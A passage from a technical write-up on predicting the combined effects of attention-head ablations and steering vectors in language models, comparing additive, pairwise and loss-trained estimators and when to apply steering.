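Here L bounds how sharply the model's response curves, D² is the average squared length of the change in activations at ε = 1, and τ and ν bound two kinds of measurement error. A smaller edit reduces the first term but increases the second. The two terms are equal at ε = √(2τ ÷ (LD²)). A full ablation has a fixed size, so an experimenter can't shrink it to make its effects more additive.

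### The additive and pairwise estimators

Let mᵢ be 1 if a mask removes head i and 0 if it keeps it. The two estimators are

additive: predicted effect = c + Σ xᵢmᵢ

pairwise: predicted effect = c + Σ xᵢmᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

where c is a constant and the last sum covers each pair of heads once. The product mᵢmⱼ is 1 only when the mask removes both heads. The pairwise estimator needs 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 coefficients for eight heads and 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 for thirteen.

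| Heads | Additive coefficients | Pairwise coefficients | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 37 | 256 |
| 13 | 14 | 92 | 8,192 |
| 144 | 145 | 10,441 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Erramilli fits these estimators with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared coefficients. The penalty keeps coefficients small unless the data support larger ones.

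A fit is underdetermined when many sets of coefficients match the measurements equally well, which is always the case when there are fewer measurements than coefficients. The penalty then determines which set is chosen. Such a fit can predict the effects of new masks well, but its accuracy depends on the penalty as well as the data.

A fit can be unusable even with enough masks. If every mask either removes both of two heads or keeps both, their two columns and the column for the pair are identical, and no method can separate the three effects. Rare combinations cause a milder problem. If each of 160 masks removes each head independently with a probability of one half, about 40 masks will remove any given pair, but with a probability of one tenth, only one or two will.

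### Held-out tests on GPT-2 small

Erramilli tested the estimators in ObserverBench on the same 13 heads, using up to 160 masks for fitting and 320 new masks for testing. Each new mask removed between four and ten heads, and Erramilli averaged its effect over 256 prompts with new names.

One additive estimator had a coefficient for each head, and another used only the number of heads removed from each group. The remaining two added interactions between groups to these counts, one for only the pair of Name Movers and Negative Name Movers and the other for all three pairs of groups. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and measured effects.

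| Estimator | 20 masks | 40 masks | 80 masks | 160 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 0.846 | 0.675 | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Group counts | 1.579 | 0.732 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| Counts and one group pair | 1.333 | 0.544 | 0.406 | 0.394 |
| Counts and all group pairs | 0.795 | 0.559 | 0.412 | 0.395 |

With 160 measurements, including all the group pairs lowered the error to 0.395, from 0.486 and 0.473 for the additive estimators. The error fell in all ten pools of test masks. R², the share of the variation in effects that the predictions explain, rose from 0.76 and 0.77 to 0.84. More data would probably not have made the additive estimators as accurate, since they barely improved between 80 and 160 measurements, and the estimators with group pairs did better with 80 than the additive ones did with 160.

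The richer estimators had more coefficients than 20 masks could determine, so the low error of 0.795 is not evidence that group pairs help when data are scarce.

These interactions are between groups of heads, so the result doesn't show which individual heads interact. In a later experiment, Erramilli fitted an estimator covering all 78 pairs of heads to 160 masks and tested it on 1,536 others. Its mean absolute error was 0.128 and its R² was 0.844. The error is a third of the earlier one, but R² is almost the same, so the effects must have varied much less in the later test. For this reason, evaluators should report R² alongside the error.

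A gain from pair terms also depends on which masks the test includes. In an earlier test on 240 masks and one template, Erramilli added the group pairs to the counts one at a time:

| Interaction added | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name Movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and Negative Name Movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
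| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Name Movers and backups interact strongly when both groups are removed entirely, but including that interaction hardly improved the predictions. Erramilli explains that including a strong interaction adds little to average accuracy if few masks remove nearly all of both groups. Someone who plans to remove both groups completely should test the estimator on masks that do that, because average accuracy could hide a large error on those masks.

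### A smaller error on Qwen

The second test in ObserverBench used the copying task on Qwen2.5-7B. Erramilli ranked the model's 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the right word, removed the top 32 one at a time, and selected eight. On new prompts, removing all eight lowered the right word's lead over the two wrong words by 3.45, while removing eight control heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.17.

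Half of the 256 masks were for fitting and half for testing. Effects were averaged over 256 prompts for fitting and 512 different prompts for testing.

| Masks measured | Additive error | Pairwise error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.354 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.202 | 0.045 |
| 64 | 0.157 | 0.039 |
| 128 | 0.121 | 0.040 |

With 128 measurements, pair terms lowered the error by 0.081 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.101). The pairwise estimator has 37 coefficients, so 16 masks are too few to determine them all. The estimator's error stops falling after 64 masks, so the remaining error may come from interactions among three or more heads, or from differences between the fitting and test prompts.

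The additive estimator was already accurate here, with an error of 0.121, or 3.5% of the effect of removing all eight heads. That may be partly due to how Erramilli chose the heads. A backup head that matters only after another head is removed would have shown little effect when removed alone, so it probably would not have been chosen. Another set of heads in the same model could have stronger interactions.

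### When pair terms bring no detected gain

Erramilli also predicted how combinations of steering vectors change Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tendency to refuse. The eight vectors came from differences between harmful and harmless prompts at eight layers. Erramilli measured this tendency by comparing the probabilities of four openings that refuse a request with those of four that comply. Erramilli fitted the estimators at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and tested them on 128 combinations and 224 prompts at a strength of 0.75.

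| Estimator | Coefficients | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with corrections for strength | 20 | 0.00379 | 0.983 |
| Pairwise | 48 | 0.00380 | 0.984 |

Adding pair terms to the estimator raised the error by 0.3%, with an interval from 3.6% worse to 5.7% better. Erramilli had set 5% in advance as the smallest improvement worth having, so the test doesn't quite rule out a useful gain, but it gives no reason to prefer the larger estimator.

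The effects were also small, with a standard deviation of about 0.036, calculated from the reported errors and R². If the score is a difference of log-probabilities, a change of that size alters the odds of refusing by roughly 4%. Most smooth responses are nearly additive over such small changes, so the result may not hold for larger edits or for removing heads.

### Calibration dimension as a stopping rule

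Additive predictions can also be wrong by a constant factor, which is much easier to correct. Suppose adding the separate effects gives predicted drops of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 for three masks, but the measured drops are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. Multiplying every prediction by 0.7 corrects all three.

Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of such corrections that brings the error on held-out interventions within a chosen tolerance. It is zero if the original predictions are good enough, one if they need a single multiplier, and two if, for example, Name Movers and Negative Name Movers need separate multipliers. In symbols, the corrected map is

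x = x₀ + Bθ

where x₀ is the original map, each column of B is an allowed correction, and θ holds the r numbers to fit. Fitting them takes roughly r well-chosen measurements, plus others for testing. The dimension depends on which corrections the experimenter allows.

If no values of θ bring the error within the tolerance, the estimator needs a pair term rather than more measurements of the same kind. In the example with heads 1 and 2, a multiplier of 4 raises the predicted joint effect from 0.5 to the correct 2.0, but it also raises the predicted separate effects from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 1.2.

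Erramilli tested scaling gradient-based predictions by a single multiplier, using a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The unscaled gradients predicted the effects of large edits with an R² of 0.818, and the multiplier raised this to 0.960. An estimator that fitted its own additive effects reached 0.969. When the multiplier was fitted to only eight measurements, R² was still 0.948. Scaling worked because the gradients overestimated all the effects but mostly got their relative sizes right.

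The tolerance should not be smaller than the noise in the measurements. Otherwise even a perfect estimator would fail the test, and the experimenter would keep adding terms to fit random variation.

### A test by other researchers

Erramilli is the sole author of both preprints, so use of the method by others is valuable. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) applied it to DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. They removed combinations of ten rows from weight matrices in the model's MLPs, or halved the rows, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting hidden pieces of DNA.

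They measured 118 combinations, used 78 for fitting and 20 for choosing the ridge penalty, and tested on the remaining 20. They then repeated this with 100 other ways of dividing the combinations. The median R² values were:

| Estimator | Fitted coefficients | Rows halved | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | 0 | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum with one multiplier | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
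| Additive | 10 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise | 55 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

A negative R² means that predicting the average effect for every combination would have been more accurate. The pairwise estimator had a lower error than the additive one in all 100 divisions, for both kinds of edit. The divisions reuse the same 118 combinations, so this is much weaker evidence than 100 separate experiments would be. The best ridge penalty varied widely between divisions, in some cases from 0.001 to 100, so individual coefficients are less trustworthy than the ranking of the estimators.

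A separate measurement supports one of the pairwise estimator's coefficients. Removing one row raised the loss by 0.022 and removing another raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.040. Tzanakakis and colleagues did not use this joint measurement to fit the estimators, yet the pairwise estimator gave that pair the largest of its 45 interaction coefficients.

They found a different pattern in SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model. Removing one row raised its loss by 287% and removing another raised it by 2%, but removing both raised it by only 2%. Failing to restore the weights between tests could produce the same numbers, so they repeated the measurements with separate code and got the same result. Removing another pair in the same layer did more damage than the two separate removals combined. The interaction measured for one pair therefore doesn't reliably predict the interaction of another,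 even within a layer.

### Many components with few important effects

With 64 components, a pairwise map has 2,080 coefficients, not counting the constant. If almost all the coefficients are zero, an experimenter can estimate the map from far fewer measurements. Erramilli tried this in an artificial system with only four nonzero coefficients, using a method that adds one term at a time. After 64 to 72 measurements, the method found the right pairs and predicted new combinations with an R² of at least 0.95. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. But Erramilli built the system to meet the method's assumptions, and a real model may have many moderate interactions.

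Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied the same principle to attention heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed heads in groups and used a small number of these tests to find the few heads that matter for an ability. Removing as few as five of those heads lowered scores on the relevant benchmark by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. This supports using joint removals to find important heads, but predicting the effect of every combination of those heads is harder.

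Finding an interaction does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its size. When Erramilli added noise to the artificial measurements, the method still identified the interacting pairs at noise levels where it no longer predicted new effects accurately.

### When to add pair terms

The following procedure combines Erramilli's stopping rule with the checks above:

1. Count the possible masks. If measuring all of them is affordable, as it may be for eight heads, do that and skip the estimator.
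2. Choose masks that resemble the planned interventions in size and in which heads they combine. Check that each pair of heads is sometimes missing together and sometimes not. Set aside some masks, and separate prompts, for testing.
3. Estimate the noise by measuring the same masks on two separate groups of prompts and comparing the results. Set a tolerance no smaller than that noise, based on how large an error would matter for the decision.
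4. Start with the sum of the separate effects, then try a single multiplier and then a fitted additive estimator. Stop at the first one whose error on validation masks is within the tolerance.
5. If the additive error is still too large, see whether it falls as the number of masks grows. If it has levelled off, add pair terms. Add only pairs of groups if there are too few masks to determine every pair of heads.
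6. Keep the pair terms only if they lower the error on masks not used for fitting by a useful amount, with an interval that excludes zero. Repeat the comparison with other divisions of the masks, and use the final test masks only once the estimator is fixed.
7. If the pairwise error is also too large, try interactions of three or more components, or a different choice of components.

A different choice of components can make an interaction disappear. Erramilli used a small compiled transformer that detects the letter A followed by B. An additive estimator that used only the previous and current letters explained about half of the variation in the detector, and adding their product as a term explained all of it. An estimator that also used the model's finished "AB" signal needed no product term, although the model and its computation were the same.

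## Choosing an intervention by its predicted effect or by its predicted loss

An experimenter who wants to lower the logit difference by a set amount can choose a mask in two ways. One is to predict each mask's average effect and choose the mask whose prediction is closest to the target. The other is to predict each mask's loss and choose the mask with the lowest prediction. The two methods can give different masks even if every prediction is exact, because an average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts.

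This choice is separate from the choice between additive and pairwise estimators, because an experimenter can fit either kind to average effects or average losses. "Pairwise" describes an estimator's features, and "loss-trained" describes the quantity it predicts. In Erramilli's main comparisons, the loss-trained and mean-effect estimators both had pair terms.

### How variation between prompts adds to the loss

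Let t be the drop in the logit difference that the experimenter wants, and Y the drop that a mask causes on one prompt. The loss on that prompt is |Y − t|, and the mask's loss R is the average over all prompts. If μ is the mask's average drop, then

R = |μ − t| + J

The first part is the distance between the average drop and the target. J is the extra loss that comes from variation between prompts.

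To see what J depends on, let a be the average overshoot, counting zero for every prompt where the drop is below the target. Let b be the average undershoot, counting zero for every prompt where the drop is above it. Overshoots and undershoots both add to the loss, so R = a + b. They cancel in the average, so μ − t = a − b. Therefore

J = (a + b) − |a − b| = 2 × the smaller of a and b

J is zero if the drop lies on the same side of the target for every prompt. It is large if the mask overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others. Here are two invented masks and the no-op with a target of 1.0:

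| Option | Drop on prompt 1 | Drop on prompt 2 | Average drop μ | Distance of μ from t | J | Loss R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask B | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask C | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The mean rule picks mask B because its average is exactly right, although mask B has the same loss as leaving the model unchanged. The loss rule picks mask C. Measuring the averages more precisely would not change the mean rule's choice.

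### Better predictions of the mean on GPT-2 small

Erramilli first tested whether an estimator that predicts average effects more accurately also chooses better masks. Four mean-effect estimators each chose one mask from a pool of 32, for ten pools and three targets (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5). Adding interactions between groups of heads had clearly lowered the prediction error. These are the averages over the 30 choices:

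| Estimator | Prediction error, all masks | Distance of the chosen mask's μ from t | J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 0.486 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| Group counts | 0.473 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Counts and one group pair | 0.394 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Counts and all group pairs | 0.395 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

The estimator with all the group pairs had a loss 0.1% lower than the per-head estimator's and 2.3% lower than the group-count estimator's. The interval for the first difference runs from 0.087 worse to 0.100 better, and the interval for the second runs from 0.063 worse to 0.128 better, so the test can't rule out a modest gain or a modest harm.

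Erramilli's explanation is that the estimators with interactions chose masks whose effects were closer to the target on average but varied more. That fits the comparison with the per-head estimator, where the distance to the target improved by 0.14 and J rose by 0.14. It doesn't fit the comparison with group counts, which came just as close to the target without interactions. In that comparison, the lower prediction error over all masks did not carry over to the few masks that the estimators chose.

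These pools did not include the no-op. Its loss always equals t, so it would have averaged 1.00 over the three targets, slightly better than all four estimators.

Erramilli also calculated how well masks could be chosen by knowing each one's exact average effect on the test prompts. This would have picked the best mask in only 3 of the 30 cases, with an average loss of 0.927, compared with 0.749 when choosing by the losses themselves. Knowing the exact average effects would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap in loss between the best estimator and the best possible choices.

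### Fitting the estimator to the loss

In the next experiment, Erramilli kept the same features but changed what the estimator predicted. For each training mask, the loss-trained estimator learned to predict the average of |Y − t| over the prompts, and the mean-effect estimator learned to predict the average of Y.

A third estimator was trained to predict |μ − t|, the distance between a mask's average drop and the target. Like the loss-trained estimator, it was specific to one target, but it did not account for variation between prompts. If the two had performed equally well, the loss-trained estimator's advantage would have come from specialising in one target rather than from accounting for variation.

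Erramilli used the estimators to choose masks from 48 pools of 32 new masks, with targets of 0.5 and 1.0, and tested the choices on 512 new prompts. Loss training lowered the average loss from 1.076 to 0.833, a reduction of 22.6% (interval for the absolute reduction: 0.114 to 0.402). The third estimator did no better than the ordinary mean-effect estimator, so the gain came from the variation. The masks chosen with the loss-trained estimator were further from the target on average, at 0.550 compared with 0.433, but their J was lower, at 0.283 compared with 0.643.

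The mean-effect estimator had a small prediction error in this test, averaging 0.128 over all the candidate masks. Yet the average effects of the masks it chose were 0.433 from the target. Some pools may have contained no mask much closer than that. The selection rule may also have contributed, because picking the mask with the closest prediction tends to favor masks whose errors make them look closer to the target than they are. An evaluator should therefore report the prediction error for the chosen masks as well as the average over all candidates.

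This is the experiment in which the unedited model failed its accuracy check. The pools also left out the option of making no edit, which had a loss of 0.750, lower than the loss-trained estimator's 0.833. The result therefore shows only that loss training ranks edits better when making no edit isn't an option.

Erramilli also fitted estimators without pair terms to the loss. The masks chosen with pair terms had 3.0% and 3.5% lower loss than those chosen without them, though both intervals include zero. Pair terms improved the prediction of average effects on GPT-2 small, but there is no reliable evidence that they improved the choice of mask, even when the estimator predicted the loss.

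### The confirmation at a target of 1.0

The main test fixed both problems by using the standard templates and adding the no-op to every pool of 30 masks. The only target was 1.0, which Erramilli had picked after a pilot. The average results over 48 pools were:

| Choice | Distance of μ from t | J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-effect estimator | 0.286 | 0.807 | 1.093 |
| Loss-trained estimator | 0.397 | 0.494 | 0.891 |
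| No-op | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Loss training lowered the loss by 18.5% compared with the mean-effect estimator, with an interval of 0.115 to 0.293 for the absolute reduction, and the loss was lower on all eight templates. Compared with the no-op, it lowered the loss by 10.9%, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.196, and the loss was lower on only six templates. The evidence that loss training improves on the mean-effect estimator is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves on the no-op.

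The mean-effect estimator did worse than the no-op, even though the no-op was available in every pool. The estimator's rule favors predicted effects close to the target. The no-op's effect of zero is a full unit from the target, and most pools contained a mask with a closer prediction. Nearly three quarters of the estimator's loss came from J, which the rule leaves out.

The loss-trained estimator's masks still missed a target of 1.0 by an average of 0.89, so ablation hit the target poorly with either estimator.

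### How the target changes the value of the no-op

After seeing the main result, Erramilli ran the same comparison at targets of 0.5 and 1.5. The table gives the losses, some of which follow from the published percentages:

| Target | Mean-effect estimator | Loss-trained estimator | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.50 |

The loss-trained estimator beat the mean-effect estimator at all three targets, with intervals that exclude zero. But at the 0.5 target it was clearly worse than the no-op, with 46.2% higher loss. Averaging over the three targets hides this result, because the loss-trained estimator beat the no-op by 10.3% on average.

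The estimator could have selected the no-op at 0.5 but often didn't, probably because it underestimated the loss of the mask it selected. The lowest of 30 predictions is often low partly because of such an error, just as the best score among many steering settings tends to be partly due to luck. In four of the 48 pools, the selected mask had a negative predicted loss, which is impossible for an average distance. To guard against this, an experimenter can make one more measurement, of the selected mask's loss on fresh prompts, and compare it with t.

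*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that choosing the best treatment for each person doesn't require accurate estimates of the treatments' effects. The argument holds for ranking masks, but deciding whether to apply any mask at all requires more accurate predictions. An estimator that understates every mask's loss by 0.3 still ranks them correctly. But the no-op's loss is known exactly, so the same error can make a harmful mask look better than the no-op.

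### The same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B

Erramilli repeated the comparison on the copying task, using the filtered prompts and the eight heads already selected in Qwen2.5-7B. Each of 16 pools held eight masks and the no-op. The targets were 25%, 50% and 75% of the effect of removing all eight heads. All the estimators used the same 37 pairwise coefficients.

| Target | Mean-effect estimator | Loss-trained estimator | No-op | Change from loss training |
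|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 12.0% lower |
| 1.73 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 17.6% lower |
| 2.59 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 2.59 | 0.7% higher |
| Average | 0.955 | 0.870 | 1.727 | 8.9% lower |

The overall gain was 8.9%, and the interval for the absolute reduction was 0.053 to 0.118. At the largest target, the two estimators tied, with an interval for the difference from 0.038 worse to 0.021 better.

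The tie may have occurred because the target was near the most that the masks can achieve. Few prompts would then overshoot it, so J would be small and the average effect would almost determine the loss. Consistent with this, the gain from loss training on GPT-2 small shrank from 29% to 19% to 11% as the target grew. An experimenter could test this conjecture by computing J at each target.

The 49.6% gain over the no-op is less impressive than it looks, because the no-op was bound to miss the targets by a lot. The targets were large, and Erramilli selected these heads because removing them has a large effect.

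Loss training did not seem to increase side effects. On 512 texts that didn't involve copying, the KL divergence from the unedited model was 0.0115 for interventions chosen by the loss-trained estimator and 0.0157 for those chosen by the mean-effect estimator.

Both sets of results come from one author, who tested two models on narrow tasks with selected heads. Part of the result follows from arithmetic, because when the score is the loss, a perfect estimator of the loss can never choose worse than a perfect estimator of the average. Beyond that, the experiments showed that J was large on GPT-2 small, and that 160 masks on GPT-2 small and 128 on Qwen were enough for an imperfect estimator trained on the loss to gain an advantage.

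### Evidence from internet routing

Other fields found gaps between the accuracy of predictions and the quality of the resulting decisions much earlier. Roughan, Thorup and Zhang (2003), in *Traffic Engineering with Estimated Traffic Matrices*, studied how internet providers route traffic. A provider often can't directly measure how much data travels between each pair of points in its network, so it estimates the amounts from the load on each link. It then chooses routes that keep the load on the busiest link as low as possible.

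Roughan and colleagues used data from a large provider's network. For each hour of one day, they set the routes using an estimate of the traffic, then simulated the real traffic on those routes. They report the load as a percentage of the day's highest load under a standard default setting.

| Data used to set the routes | Average error | Average load on the busiest link |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gravity model | 67% | 57.5 |
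| General gravity model | 30% | 58.6 |
| Tomogravity | 13% | 47.1 |
| True traffic | 0% | 44.4 |

Cutting the error from 67% to 30% made the routing slightly worse. The error is an average over all pairs of points, while congestion depends on a single link, so an estimate can improve almost everywhere without improving at that link. The most accurate of the three estimates still gave the best routing.

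The best decision rule also depended on the quality of the estimate. With the true traffic, a more flexible routing method reached an average load of 42.5, lower than the 44.4 in the table. With the tomogravity estimates, it sent traffic round a loop during one hour, and the load on the busiest link reached about 400 times the highest load under the default routing. After Roughan and colleagues added a penalty for loops, the flexible method still averaged 53.5, compared with 47.1 for the simpler one. An evaluator should therefore test a decision rule with the estimates it will use.

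### Training a predictor on its decisions

Decision-focused learning, a branch of operations research, trains predictors to lead to good decisions. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) measures decision quality by regret, the gap between the result of the chosen decision and the best result possible with full information. In the first GPT-2 experiment, the best estimator's regret was 1.015 − 0.749 = 0.266.

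Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, tested the idea on electricity generation. A neural network forecast demand for each of the next 24 hours, and a scheduler used the forecast to decide how much power to generate. They trained one network to minimise forecasting error and another to minimise the cost of the resulting schedule, in which a shortage cost far more than a surplus. The first network made more accurate forecasts, but the second network's schedules cost 38.6% less on later data. Training on cost also gave better average results in a second application, trading power with a battery, but the improvements were not statistically significant.

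Decision-focused training can help even when the average is the right thing to predict. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, studied problems in which the cost is a sum of unknown quantities, such as the travel times of the roads on a route. The expected time for a route is then the sum of the expected times for its roads, so perfect averages would always lead to the best route. But real predictions contain errors, and training on the quality of the route, unlike ordinary regression, distinguishes errors that change the route from errors that don't. In their experiments, the benefit generally grew as the prediction model matched reality less well.

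A good predictor can therefore lead to bad decisions in two ways. In the routing problem that Elmachtoub and Grigas studied, the averages contain all the information needed for the decision, but the prediction errors occur where they change it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the averages leave out some of that information, so even perfect predictions of them usually lead to the wrong mask. The 2023 survey's point that a perfect prediction always gives a perfect decision applies only when the predictor supplies everything the decision depends on.

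Erramilli's loss-trained estimator addresses the missing information, but its training doesn't prioritize the errors that affect which mask is chosen. Ridge regression fits it to the losses of all 160 masks, so an error on a mask with a very high loss counts as much as an error on one of the best. Suppose three masks have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Predictions of 0.26, 0.25 and 2.0 are very accurate but lead to choosing the second mask, while much less accurate predictions of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 lead to choosing the first, which has the lowest loss.

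Training directly on the loss of the chosen mask is harder, because a small change in the predictions either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead train on a substitute loss that is easier to minimise. *DT²* (2026) trains a simulator to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly, which is close to the ablation task. Erramilli's comparisons include neither kind of estimator, so they may understate what training for the decision can achieve.

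The decision also affects which masks are worth measuring. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, which has the same title as the survey, Liu (2026) argues that collecting data wherever predictions are most uncertain is poorly suited to making decisions. In the ablation task, an experimenter could gain little from measuring a mask with a very uncertain effect if even the most favourable value would leave it worse than the no-op. It would be more useful to remeasure two masks that are nearly tied for the lowest loss.

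### Prediction error and success in a robot

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) provide recent evidence from another group in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*. They trained probes to read an object's position from the activations of models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one comparison, they changed the robot's starting pose but kept the object's starting position the same. The probe's average error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 millimetres, while the robot's successes fell from 106 to 52 out of 128.

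The new pose also changed the geometry of the task and the movements it required, so the task may have been harder. The robot never received the probe's predictions, so the comparison doesn't test a choice based on an estimate. It is evidence only that the conditions with the lowest prediction error need not have the most successes.

Another test by Kim and colleagues is more relevant to interventions. On ordinary recordings of a robot opening a drawer, a probe for one model predicted the drawer's position with an average error of 5.6 millimetres. When they moved the drawer while holding the robot's pose fixed, the probe's prediction moved only 18% as far as the drawer did, and its average error rose to 74 millimetres. On ordinary recordings, the probe could have relied on the robot's pose, which changes as the drawer opens. The artificial combinations of pose and position may also have been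 unlike anything in the training data. The contrast between small and large errors did not appear for a mug that could move freely, because the probe's error was already large on ordinary recordings.

### When a mean-effect estimator is the better choice

The same mean-effect estimator works for any target. If the experimenter changes the target drop from 1.0 to 1.5, the predicted averages stay the same and only the choice of intervention changes, while a loss-trained estimator needs refitting. Donti and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of ordinary training, which is justified regardless of how the model is later used.

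The advantage is smaller if the experimenter has kept the effect on each prompt. They can then calculate mask B's loss at any target from its separate drops of 0 and 2.0, so refitting requires no new runs of the model. They can't calculate the loss from mask B's average of 1.0 alone. Researchers who publish ablation results should therefore include the effects on individual prompts, or at least their spread.

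Changing the loss can make an estimator easier to reuse. With a squared loss, the split becomes

average of (Y − t)² = (μ − t)² + variance of Y

The variance doesn't depend on the target, so one estimator for the average and another for the variance would work for every target. At a target of 1.0, mask B scores 0 + 1 = 1 and mask C scores 0.09 + 0 = 0.09, so the squared loss also favours mask C. But squaring gives much more weight to large misses, which may not match what the experimenter cares about.

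In some tasks, the average effect is enough to choose an intervention. If the aim is to lower the logit difference as far as possible, the loss is minus the effect and its average is −μ. The average is also enough for steering when the experimenter wants the largest average effect at a fixed side effect. It is enough, too, if every mask has about the same J, or if the effects of all the masks stay on one side of the target. An experimenter can check these last two conditions on the training prompts before choosing an estimator.

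There is also a statistical argument for estimating first and deciding afterwards. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that this approach gives lower regret than fitting directly to the decision if the model's form is correct and there is enough data. The order reverses if the form is wrong. Donti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated stock-ordering problem, where ordinary fitting did better only when the true relationship and the model were both linear. *DFF* (2025) also notes that decision-focused training on limited data can introduce biases from the decision problem.

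These results support mean-effect estimators less than they may seem to, because the models in the proof describe the whole distribution of the unknown quantity, which is enough to calculate any loss. The equivalent for ablation would estimate the distribution of a mask's effects over prompts, but a mean-effect estimator gives only the mean of that distribution.

The mean-effect estimator remains useful for explaining the model, because its coefficients are estimates of how much each head or pair of heads contributes to the drop in the logit difference. The coefficients of an estimator trained on the loss also depend on the target. For example, if removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on every prompt, removing it reduces the loss when the other removals fall short of the target, but increases the loss when they already exceed the target. An experimenter who wants both an explanation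 and a good choice of mask can fit both estimators to the same measurements, without any extra model runs.

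## Deciding during use when to steer and how strongly

The experiments so far used one fixed vector, mask or strength for every prompt. Instead, we can use an estimate computed while the model runs to steer only some prompts, or to set the steering strength from the current activations. Choosing which prompts to steer requires only a good detector, but setting the strength also requires the estimate to track how the edit affects the model.

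### Thresholds, budgets and expected loss

Suppose a probe gives the probability p that a prompt will lead to a harmful answer. Steering prevents the harm half the time, but does 1 unit of damage whether or not the answer would have been harmful. Steering is then worthwhile if 0.5 × p × the size of the harm is greater than 1. The threshold for p is 20% if the harm is 10 units and 50% if it is 4. The right threshold therefore depends on the sizes of the harm and the damage as well as on the probe.

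This calculation needs probabilities, but a probe's raw score is usually on a different scale. The experimenter has to check, for example, that about 30% of the prompts scored at 30% lead to harm.

If the number of interventions is limited, the cases also compete with each other. Suppose only one intervention is available for these two:

| Case | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm |
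|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The intervention should go to case A, even though case B is three times as likely to be harmful. AUROC doesn't account for the size of the harm, so it can't be used to tell whether the wrong case was chosen.

### Switching on "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tested a switch in their experiment with "I don't know" answers, which used factual questions from PopQA. Steering had raised such answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, where the model's wrong answers varied. It raised them by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, where at least four of five sampled answers repeated the same wrong answer. Llama and Gemma made more confident errors than uncertain ones, so steering left many of their mistakes in place.

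Steering also turned some correct answers into "I don't know". To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker used a probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. They trained it to predict whether any of the model's six attempts would be correct, and steered only the questions it flagged. They set the threshold to flag about 10% of the questions the model answered correctly. The steering vector was still the mean difference.

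To pass a test fixed in advance, the switch had to keep at least 80% of the rise on uncertain errors and lose at most half as many correct answers as steering every question did. A later comparison used a switch based on the entropy of the first answer token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and measuring it doesn't require a probe.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
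|---|---|---|---|
| Steering every question: rise on uncertain errors | 44.4 points | 30.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Steering every question: correct answers lost | 63 of 845 | 14 of 472 | 5 of 644 |
| Probe switch: share of the rise kept | 65% | 84% | 95% |
| Probe switch: correct answers lost | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy switch: share of the rise kept | 90% | 76% | 98% |
| Entropy switch: correct answers lost | 29 | 6 | 4 |

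The probe switch passed only in Qwen, and the entropy switch only in Llama. In Gemma, steering lost so few correct answers that a switch could save very few. Changing the probe's threshold didn't help in Llama, because every threshold loose enough to keep 80% of the rise also lost more than half as many correct answers. In Qwen, the probe passed at thresholds between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the scores for correctly answered questions, so its success didn't depend on a single threshold.

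Because the pass mark is arbitrary and steering every question more weakly also preserves correct answers, Sadeghi and Becker estimated what weaker steering would achieve if it lost as many correct answers as the probe switch. They estimated a rise on uncertain errors of 25 points in Llama, 12 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma, compared with 29, 25 and 17 for the switch. The switch did better in all three models, but by a wide margin only in Qwen.

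Which option is best depends on how bad it is to lose a correct answer. The table below works this out for Llama's 180 uncertain errors, counting each wrong answer avoided as a gain of 1:

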